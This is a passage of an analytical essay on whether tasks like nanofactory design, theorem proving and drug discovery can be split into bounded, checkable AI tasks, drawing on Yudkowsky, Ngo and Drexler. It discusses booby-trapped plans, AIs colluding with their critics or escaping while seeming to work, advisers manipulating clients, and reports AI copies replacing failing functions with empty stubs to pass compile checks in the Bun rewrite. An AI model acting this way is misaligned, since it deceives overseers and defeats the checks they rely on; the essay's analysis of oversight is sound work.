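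However, a long series of trials requires more planning. An AI that designs a machine in one enormous calculation could resemble AlphaFold, which takes an input, gives an answer and stops. An AI running a two-year research programme has to keep pursuing its goal through repeated failures, work out which failures matter, and obtain equipment and money. Ngo hoped to avoid training AIs to do this, and an AI that can do it is much closer to what Yudkowsky fears.

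This makes it harder to use nanotechnology as an example of a task that is quick and sure to need a dangerous planner. It is easier to imagine a narrow program doing the work if it is mostly calculation, but harder to imagine an AI finishing it within a week and in secret if it depends on experiment. Yudkowsky can reply that the calculation might itself need a planner, because the AI would have to decide which problems to work on and in what order. He may be right, but people once thought the same about predicting how proteins fold, which narrow programs can now do.

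People can do some of the planning. In the Google project, chemists adjusted the first plan, worked out why it had failed and helped to design the next round, so the AI could do much of the chemistry without being in charge of the project.

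## Can a large engineering project be split into bounded tasks?

If people could divide the invention of molecular nanotechnology as they divided the Google project, each AI might have only a bounded task, with output that others can check. No AI would have to pursue the whole invention, so nanotechnology would no longer be an example of work that needs a dangerous planner.

### Many services and no single agent

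Drexler himself made the best-known case for working this way in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He complains that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a single mind pursuing goals, a picture that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. He prefers to think of AI systems as products that provide services. A service takes a request, uses limited time and computing power, and returns a result. A translation program might become better than any human translator, and know a huge amount about the world, without trying to change it. Drexler calls a full range of such services "comprehensive AI services". Some of them would develop new services, so AI research could speed up without any one system redesigning itself.

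Drexler uses engineering design to show how this might work, because it seems to call for the very abilities that worry people. A good design system has to understand the world, make plans and talk to its clients. He divides the work roughly like this:

1. One system talks with the client and turns their words and sketches into an informal description.
2. A second turns the description into a technical specification, which the client can revise.
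3. A third proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification, again and again.
4. A library stores good designs for later projects.
5. Other systems screen the finished design and compare it with its rivals before anyone builds it.

Human engineers organize their work in much the same way, and a single AI agent would have to do all the same jobs internally. "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away," Drexler writes. He also expects competition to favour components that do only their assigned task, since doing anything else takes time. That would eliminate components that waste effort, but perhaps not those whose extra abilities take almost no resources to keep.

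He also answers the worry that an AI adviser would manipulate its clients. Suppose a client follows some advice with probability p, and the result is worth V if they follow it and W if they don't. An AI trained to get good results is in effect raising pV + (1 − p)W, which it can do by flattering the client or hiding the risks to increase p. If developers score the AI only on V, it gains nothing by increasing p.

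This removes one reason for manipulation. But a plan could still get a high V by manipulating other people after the client has accepted it. Yudkowsky gave Ngo a similar reply in 2021 about AIs that plan only for hypothetical situations. Drexler himself warns that companies competing for customers may sell advice that is appealing but harmful.

### Somebody has to hold the goal

In his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that some problems are hard because they contain many smaller problems. An easy way to solve them all is to learn patterns of thought that work on every one, and he expects training to find those patterns before it finds a separate trick for each. This applies his argument about red and blue cars to the parts of one project.

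A simpler objection, which doesn't depend on how AIs learn, is that someone or something has to remember what the project is for, choose what to try next and sort out problems when the parts don't fit. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software gave results in imperial units and another team's expected metric, even though each team had done a sensible job of its own part.

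Drexler gives these jobs to people. He expects leaders to let AI make decisions that have to be fast, such as when to fire a defensive missile, but to keep control of strategy. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and even a hurried leader has time to pick from a short list. An organization can also hold a goal that no single member fully understands, by spreading it across contracts, specifications and meetings. So the objection shows that the goal must be somewhere in the project, but not that it has to be in an AI.

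Critics have also pointed out that Drexler's report paid too little attention to general-purpose models. Many readers took him to expect a separate AI for every task, but the industry went on to use the same few models for nearly everything. Drexler had allowed for this by arguing that a system can know a great deal and still do a narrow job. But if a general model does the job, the job stays narrow mainly because people choose to keep it narrow, and they can change their minds.

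### Splitting up a nanofactory

Nobody has a complete design for a nanofactory, so any division of the work is a guess. Here is one, with six parts:

| Part | Input | How to check the output | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool chemistry | A reaction to perform and the surface to perform it on | Simulate the tool, then try it thousands of times and count the failures | Yes |
| Positioning | An arm's size and load, and how far its tip may stray | Calculate the stiffness, then measure a real arm | Yes |
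| Error correction | A list of known faults and how often each occurs | Cause each fault on purpose and see whether the machine repairs it | Yes, for faults on the list |
| Assembly order | The finished part and the reactions available | A program checks that the tool can reach every site and each half-built stage is stable | Yes, though the search may be huge |
| Integration | All the designs above and the purpose of the factory | Run the factory | Only if the other designs can stay as they are |
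| Choice of experiments | Everything known so far, the remaining budget and the goal | Wait and see whether the project makes progress | Each round can be, but the whole programme isn't |

The first four tasks look a lot like the one AlphaFold was built for, though they may still be extremely difficult. CBN's researchers have already done some of the tool chemistry, but someone first had to decide that removing silicon atoms was worth the effort. Someone also has to find out which faults belong on the list, and Moriarty's team learned about some of the faults on diamond only by spending months working with it.

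Most of the planning is in the last two rows. Suppose the assembly program reports that an arm is too thick to reach into a corner of the part it is building. An arm half as thick would fit, but it would be only a sixteenth as stiff, because a rod's stiffness against bending depends on the fourth power of its thickness. If the original arm had a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the new one would have about 0.6. At room temperature, the chance that the arm's tip would be a whole atom's spacing out of place in a given direction would rise from less than one in ten trillion to about one in seventeen.

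The project could keep the thin arm and cool the factory, or ask the chemists for a tool with a longer reach. It could also redesign the part to remove the corner, or accept the mistakes and rely on error correction. Each option makes some other group's job harder, so a program that optimizes only one group's work can't choose between them. The best choice depends on what the factory is for and how much time and money remain.

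People could make that choice and then write a new set of bounded requests. The delay might be small if the experiments are slow. A project with a hundred rounds of experiments at eight days each would take 900 days instead of 800 if managers spent a day thinking after each round. If each round were a ten-minute calculation, the same hundred days of thinking would turn less than a day's work into more than three months. So the slower the experiments are, the more time people have to do the planning themselves.

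### A hundred steps

Small mistakes add up over a long project, as they do when a machine places thousands of atoms. If n steps all have to be right, and each is right with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that every step is right is rⁿ. With 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, that chance is about 37%. With 1,000, it is about one in 23,000.

Checking the steps greatly improves these odds. Suppose each attempt at a step is right with probability r, a check catches a share c of wrong results and never rejects a right one, and workers redo a step until its result passes. A result that passes is then right with probability r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − c)). The table shows the chance that a whole project succeeds if r is 99%.

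| Share of mistakes the check catches | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies to a single agent, which can also check its own work. Splitting the project gives people natural places to check the work, but it also adds handovers, where mistakes like the one with the Mars orbiter can occur.

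The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of mistakes will together catch 91% if they miss things independently, but only 70% if they have exactly the same blind spots. Copies of one AI model probably share a lot of blind spots. In Google's project, a single mistaken assumption spoiled nearly the whole first round of experiments.

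### A million lines of code in eleven days

Software provides the best recent evidence about splitting up large projects. Bun is a program that runs code written in the JavaScript language. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had grown tired of worrying about crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate all of Bun's 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how it went. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.)

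Sumner set the goal and made the main decisions, which were to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. Sumner and Claude then spent about three hours writing a guide to the translation. After a trial on three files, the work ran in about fifty automated loops. In each loop, one copy of Claude wrote or fixed some code, at least two more looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. At the busiest times, about 64 copies were running.

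None of the code worked when the copies finished writing it. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which became a list of small jobs. Bun's own tests came next, and they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On Linux there were about 60,000 of them, making well over a million separate checks. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed them all without anyone skipping or deleting a test. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

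When the bounded task was to get the code to compile, some copies of Claude replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. The code then passed the check without doing what it was meant to do. Sumner fixed this by changing the reviewers' instructions.

The tests also missed 19 faults that surfaced later. In one, a copy of Claude translating a file replaced the number 2,048 with a placeholder of 64 and left a note that a later phase would correct it. The copy had finished its task, and no later task included going back to the file, so the placeholder stayed. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit that limit.

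GitHub moved more slowly when it rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite took about fourteen and a half weeks and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. AI agents wrote the code in 128 batches, which went through automated tests and human review. The batches totaled more than 800,000 lines, an average of over 6,000 each, which is a lot for a person to read closely. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before AI agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) includes both projects among several similar ones at large companies.

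These projects show that AIs working on small pieces can together produce something very large. But Bun and Copilot already worked, so each new version was right if it behaved like the old one. A nanofactory project would lack this advantage because there is no existing nanofactory to compare with.

### A plan too complicated to check

Several people raised this problem in the comments under the 2021 dialogue. One imagined asking an AI for a plan to build nanobots and getting a booby trap that looked like a plan. To be safe, people would have to know that the AI was really trying to do what they asked, which would mean they had already solved alignment. Otherwise, they would have to completely understand a plan they hadn't been clever enough to come up with, and the commenter thought relying on this was "awfully fraught". Another danger was that the AI would break out of its computer while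 people thought it was still working on the plan.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, and splitting the plan makes each answer smaller. An engineer who could never have invented an arm can still measure how stiff it is. But parts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. One group might let the factory use less pure ingredients to save money, while another removes a limit on copying to speed up production. Each change is reasonable, but together they bring the factory closer to something that could multiply outdoors. Someone has to look for such combinations during integration, when the only complete test is to run the factory.

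People could test a benchtop machine fairly safely by starting with a very small factory that depends on an ingredient they control. This wouldn't help with the nanosystems Yudkowsky imagined for melting GPUs, since those have to work outside the lab.

Drexler would have other AIs look for flaws in the plan. A booby trap would then get through only if the AI that proposed it colluded with its critics, which he thinks requires peculiar and fragile conditions. Yudkowsky disagreed in the comments on a later Drexler post. He would rather build one AI that thinks only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that goes off if it ever starts thinking about minds. AIs that spy on each other have to be good at thinking about deception, and he doesn't want any AI to be good at that. He expected people to fail with either approach, but thought his was safer.

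Yudkowsky's worry applies mainly to critics that have to judge another AI's motives. A critic can look for a weak joint or a missing limit on copying without thinking about minds. The reviewers in Sumner's project worked this way and caught serious bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible. But those bugs were accidental. An AI trying to hide something would presumably put it where the reviewers were least likely to look.

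### The fusion generator

Another commenter under the dialogue worried more about people asking for the wrong thing, and mentioned a scenario in which someone asks a powerful AI to design a fusion generator that is cheap and simple to build. The AI does so honestly, the generator works, and the plans spread around the world. Then somebody realizes that the design is easy to turn into a bomb, which nobody had thought to ask about.

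Dividing up the work could make such an oversight more likely. A service that designs magnets gets a question about magnets, and perhaps only the people who wrote the original request can ask what else the machine could do. Drexler suggests using AIs that predict what people would object to, so that designers don't overlook an important concern. He also wants the design service to look thoroughly for dangers and report them to both users and regulators. Asking how someone could misuse the machine would then become one more task. That is well worth doing and would probably have caught the problem with the generator, but nobody can check that a list of dangers is complete.

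Today's AIs still don't reliably notice what people leave unsaid. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test of AI agents on personal tasks that use someone's emails, calendar and other records. In one task, the agents missed that a child needed collecting from school 79.5% of the time. About a tenth of the attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke a safety requirement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted. These failures are much less serious than an accidental bomb design, but they have a similar cause, which is that people don't think to state every requirement, such as that a child still needs picking up.

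### Who does the planning

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on some of the less bounded work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background themselves. In October the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Those are serious weaknesses in anyone who has to choose the next experiment. Epoch's staff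 set the tasks and graded the answers by hand, whereas Sumner could leave most of the checking to a computer.

This suggests that AI is further ahead on the first four rows of the nanofactory table than on the last two. But the gap may not last, since Claude Fable's score rose by about 17 points in a month.

AIs can also divide up some large projects themselves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which one engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Fable started with an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days. The result runs on a laptop, with its own drivers, file storage, windows and login screen. The engineer set the goal, but Fable split up the work and made the pieces fit together. Fable had no old version to copy line by line, but there are many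 existing operating systems to learn from. It is also easy to check whether a new one starts.

Projects that affect many people still involve a lot of planning besides writing code. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* describes how seven Anthropic engineers with AI tools took five months to replace the system that stores the company's code, while a similar project at Google took a larger team more than four years. Such a project starts with finding out what each team needs and ends with moving everybody to the new system without interrupting their work.

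Drexler is probably right that nobody needs a single AI agent to run a project like a nanofactory. People could do the integration and choose the experiments, and if the experiments are slow, this wouldn't delay the project much. But his claim that general-purpose agents offer no compelling advantage over services looks doubtful, because an agent can save its owner the trouble of supervising. The engineer who let Fable run for eight days wasn't being reckless, and a company racing to build the first nanofactory would have a much stronger reason to do the same. Yudkowsky's argument from nanotechnology to a dangerous planner therefore needs a further premise, that people in a hurry will hand over the planning even when they could keep it. That premise is quite likely true, but it concerns competition between companies and has little to do with chemistry.

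## Mathematics as a test case

Proving a theorem is about as bounded as difficult work gets, and Ngo used it as an example early in his first 2021 session with Yudkowsky. He asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Ngo imagined one AI setting problems and another solving them until the solver was far better than any human. He didn't see why the solver would pick up goals about the outside world.

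Yudkowsky answered that his view ruled out very little. He thought that if anyone found a pivotal act that required only proofs, with no need to explain them to people, research on it should come before everything else, though he wouldn't know how to build the AI safely. He also described a case in which something like Ngo's plan might work. Suppose aliens promised humanity an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of three whole numbers, two of which add up to the third. People could try to build a "shallow mind" that memorized a huge number of proof patterns through self-play and searched through them, without understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do.

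The story includes aliens because no known theorem would save the world by itself. Yudkowsky denied that helping to solve alignment was much like proving the ABC conjecture. He also thought Ngo was underestimating what deep mathematics involves. Minds that evolved to chip handaxes and deal with each other can prove theorems, so he found it plausible that an AI trained to prove theorems could acquire those other skills. He thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were no smarter than a village idiot, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

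### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small part of it, the kernel, confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

`theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof is the single word `rfl`. It is short for "reflexivity", and it tells Lean that the two sides turn out to be the same thing. Lean builds whole numbers from 0 and an operation S, which means "the next number", so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The kernel can therefore work out that

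2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the two sides no longer match and Lean rejects the file.

A short proof can also cover infinitely many cases. To show that 0 + n = n for every whole number n, it is enough to check that the equation holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for n, it also holds for the next number, S(n). The second condition is true because 0 + S(n) = S(0 + n) = S(n).

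The kernel applies the same test to every proof, including any from an AI that wanted to deceive its readers. Kernels can have bugs, and Lean's had a serious one this year. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

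A Lean file is also a program, and running a stranger's program can be risky. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that Anthropic asked its writer to look at 13 million lines of code that Claude had written. The writer first isolated the code from the rest of the computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete files. It is safer to extract the bare proof, which can't run anything, and give only that to the checkers.

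### Checking the statement

Lean can't check whether somebody has proved the theorem they meant to prove. Xena gives an example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right, but Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This makes the statement false, but Lean still accepts it as properly written.

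That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the result. A worse mistake would be to add a condition that no number can meet, such as requiring n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. The theorem would then be true, trivial to prove and worthless. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates similar tricks with seven tiny files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three deceptive files passed every automated check, and a reader could catch them only by looking at the statement and its definitions.

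A paper and its code can also differ without anyone intending to mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its AI, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of those 290 the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but someone who heard only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would easily assume it did.

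Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed just to state it take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most exotic definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

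When a proof is machine-checked, people don't have to check the argument themselves, but they still have to make sure the theorem is the one they wanted proved. The same problem arises with the fusion generator that turns out to be a bomb, although a theorem is usually much easier to specify than a safe machine.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would mean that the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as possible.

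Progress on the Riemann hypothesis was very fast in 2026. In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt a proof. It failed, but it raised the share of zeros proved to lie where the hypothesis predicts from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

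The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
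3. The code proves that statement and not some other. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, including two that themselves have formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis takes only a line or two, so people had very little to read. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker took 28 minutes to check the whole proof and another took just over three. By comparison, Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that people spent about 20 work-years writing a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres.

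The AI was an internal version of Claude, a general language model, and it had expert help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says he had Claude work with him on combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, then guided them both to the corresponding setting for the real problem, where Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument is based on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement, which relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work on whole numbers. Alpöge looked for a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

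It's hard to call this a shallow search. Yudkowsky had allowed that a shallow mind might prove one theorem "only mildly" beyond human reach, but mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. OpenAI's proof of the weaker version fits Yudkowsky's description somewhat better. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that proof uses many things people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different. But until people understand the full proof properly, we can't rule out that it too is a very long combination of familiar moves.

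### Two more surprises

3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether n variables, each either true or false, can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods had reduced this to about 2^(0.39n). Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, such improvements had a limit because, for some fixed number c above zero, every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps.

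In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that AI had refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c > 0 it beats 2^(cn) on large enough puzzles. The method also counts all the solutions. If the exponent were the square root of n (the real one is different), the number of steps for 10,000 variables would fall from about 2^3,900 to 2^100, which is still far too many for any computer.

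An internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (roughly ten million words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's internal model found its refutation on the same day, and that Lean had verified it by the next. Yudkowsky's best case in 2021 was a period of three months to two years in which only a very few groups had AGI. The coincidence suggests that no single group should count on a long lead, but it doesn't show how long such a period would last, since both companies could be among the few.

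OpenAI's AI also improved on the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, which takes about n log n steps for n measurements. In early October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that did slightly better for both the Fourier transform and the multiplication of whole numbers, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. By late November, according to Andreas Maier in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, OpenAI had proved that the transform takes about n√(log n) operations and can't take fewer. The proof, which Lean has checked, applies to the standard setting in which a computer only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. For a million measurements, √(log n) is about 4.5 and log n is about 20, so the saving is at most modest, and extra overhead might cancel it.

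A result can be called "AI-generated" however specialized the system was and however many hints it had. The refutation from Anthropic is the clearest example of an AI doing the inventing alone, while the Riemann proof shows what a general model can do when an expert chooses the direction.

### Proofs without explanations

A proof without an explanation is unusually safe to accept from an AI. If people only need to know that the theorem is true, the AI never has to persuade them of anything. That is why Yudkowsky specified a pivotal act that wouldn't require explaining theorems to humans.

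But mathematicians want the explanation. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Fields Medalist James Maynard was excited that somebody had solved the problem but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. He also noted that no human fully understands it yet. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, made a similar complaint in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, saying that a person who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind it, which is often worth more than the solution.

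People can sometimes explain a proof themselves. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. With 17 million lines of Lean code, they will probably ask an AI for help, and to explain the code well, the AI has to consider what its readers know and where they'll get confused. Someone can check each step of the explanation against the code, but no program can check whether it gives readers a fair picture. The same would be true of a nanofactory design that people needed to understand before building it.

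### Abilities that arrive together

AI has made dramatic progress in mathematics and humanity has survived, which answers Ngo's literal question. But his hypothetical AI was trained mainly on theorems, whereas the AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis belongs to a family of models that also write software, draft emails and run long projects.

DeepMind did build something closer to what Ngo had in mind. Its AlphaProof system learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI did better than these specialized systems, each solving five of that year's problems with proofs written in ordinary English.

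General-purpose AI models have also done original work. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* describes an OpenAI result from May 2026 that challenged a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. A later version, Fable 5.2, designed an operating system in eight days. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two of OpenAI's general models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

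Yudkowsky's comparison of red and blue cars predicts roughly this pattern, in which one model is good at many things. But the abilities may have arrived together because developers trained the same models on all of them, rather than because one brings the others. Mathematics, programming and breaking into test networks all have results that a computer can score, and developers train models on many such tasks. To separate the explanations, someone would have to train a very strong model only on mathematics and see what else it could do. AlphaProof is some evidence that such a system could stay narrow, but it was much weaker than today's models.

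Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, partly fits the second explanation. He wrote that the methods should generalize to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and compared the proof to a company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers two possibilities: that the methods will generalize this way, and that the same models will struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work so far support the second. If ease of testing is what matters, molecular nanotechnology should come later than its difficulty alone would suggest, because the tests are slow and somebody has to build the equipment.

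### The work and the answer

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into a giant computer to help with the calculation. Nothing like that happened in November. This is reassuring about Claude, but Bostrom's AI was far more powerful and would do anything to get the answer.

He was also right that a harmless answer doesn't guarantee a harmless search. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good recent case. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Anthropic wanted a version in Lean. This proof was the 13 million lines that Xena describes isolating. A team of Claude agents worked on it largely alone for eleven days, writing statements, checking each other's statements and proving them. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line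 goal.

Anyone can check the result without trusting Claude, but the agents spent those eleven days doing many of the things that Ngo hoped to avoid training an AI to do. They pursued a goal over a long period, divided up the work and kept going after failures. A developer can restrict such agents by limiting their time and keeping them off the internet. The proof checker can't replace these restrictions, because it would catch an agent that cheated on a lemma but not one that tried to copy itself to another machine.

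### A result that opens locks

Arbital's comparison with a deck of cards used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of good news that doesn't end the AI race. That looks right so far, as several companies are still racing. But some mathematical discoveries could change who holds power. Much of the internet's security depends on problems that people believe are hard, such as factoring the product of two large primes. Anyone who discovered a fast method could read other people's messages or forge their signatures.

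On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They don't see an immediate threat to the public, and newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

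A mathematical attack on a code needs no laboratory and could spread as fast as an email, so in some ways it resembles a nanotechnology story more than a new drug. It is also very easy to check, since whoever claims to have broken the code can decrypt a message. Lean could confirm that the attack works, but not that publishing it is a good idea, so a bounded task with a perfectly checkable answer can still be dangerous.

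Breaking a code would still give an AI much less leverage than a replicator would. People can replace a weak code, although this takes years and doesn't protect messages already recorded. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so neither could count on being the only one. Reading everyone's email might help an AI to take over, but it would still have to act on what it read. The example does show that "it only does mathematics" is a poor reason to leave an AI unsupervised.

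### Proofs about machines

Formal proof can be used outside pure mathematics, including on software. Programmers usually test software by running it on examples, which can miss an input that makes it fail, whereas a proof can cover every input. The difficulty has been the amount of work required. It took 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small central part of an operating system.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it had to fix bugs first. For one library, used with RISC-V computer chips, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size.

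A program proved to have no memory errors can still send money to the wrong account, because sending it to the right one is a separate property that someone would have to state before Claude could prove it. The proofs also cover only the software and assume that the chip works as its designers intended. Proving properties of software is still a large advance on mathematics alone, because software controls real machines.

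Formal proof would suit some parts of a nanofactory very well. A proof could show that an assembly program never sends an arm through a part it has already built, or that the control software never permits more than a hundred copies of the factory. Proof is weaker where the software depends on chemistry. A theorem that a germanium tool always releases its carbon would apply to a model of the tool, and the usual models aren't accurate enough to establish how the real tool behaves, so it might fail to release the carbon even if Lean had certified every line of the calculation.

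## Drug discovery and fusion as test cases

Drug companies can't prove in advance that a medicine will work in the human body, so they test it in patients and wait for the results. Fusion engineers likewise have to build a machine to see whether it works. We know both goals are possible, since thousands of medicines already work and the Sun runs on fusion. The biggest doubt about nanotechnology, whether it is possible at all, therefore doesn't apply to these fields, and they show what AI can do when most of the delay comes from physical trials.

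### A drug for scarred lungs

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scar tissue gradually takes over the lungs. Half of untreated patients die within two or three years, and the established drugs slow the disease without reversing it. Rentosertib is a new pill for it from Insilico Medicine, a company that used AI to choose both the drug's target and the drug. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe the early work:

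1. A program called PandaOmics ranked genes as possible targets. It used data from patients' tissue, maps of how genes interact, and the text of papers, trial records and grant applications. The staff had told it to consider only certain kinds of protein that a small molecule could block and that were fairly new as targets. A protein called TNIK came first.
2. A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose shape other researchers had already worked out. Chemists made the most promising ones. Some gripped TNIK tightly, but liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they barely dissolved in water. Further rounds of changes led to rentosertib.
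3. The team tried the drug on lung cells from patients and then on mice with chemically damaged lungs. A low dose cut the scarred area by more than half, and higher doses by more than three quarters.
4. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers found the drug safe enough to continue.

Nobody had tried TNIK as a target for this disease before the AI program identified it from scattered clues. But Ren and colleagues cite earlier work tying TNIK to several of the pathways that drive fibrosis, and an older TNIK blocker had already reduced one fibrosis-related change in lung cells. Zuojun Xu, the doctor leading the later trials, therefore gives the AI a little too much credit by saying in a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026) that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

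### Seventy-one patients

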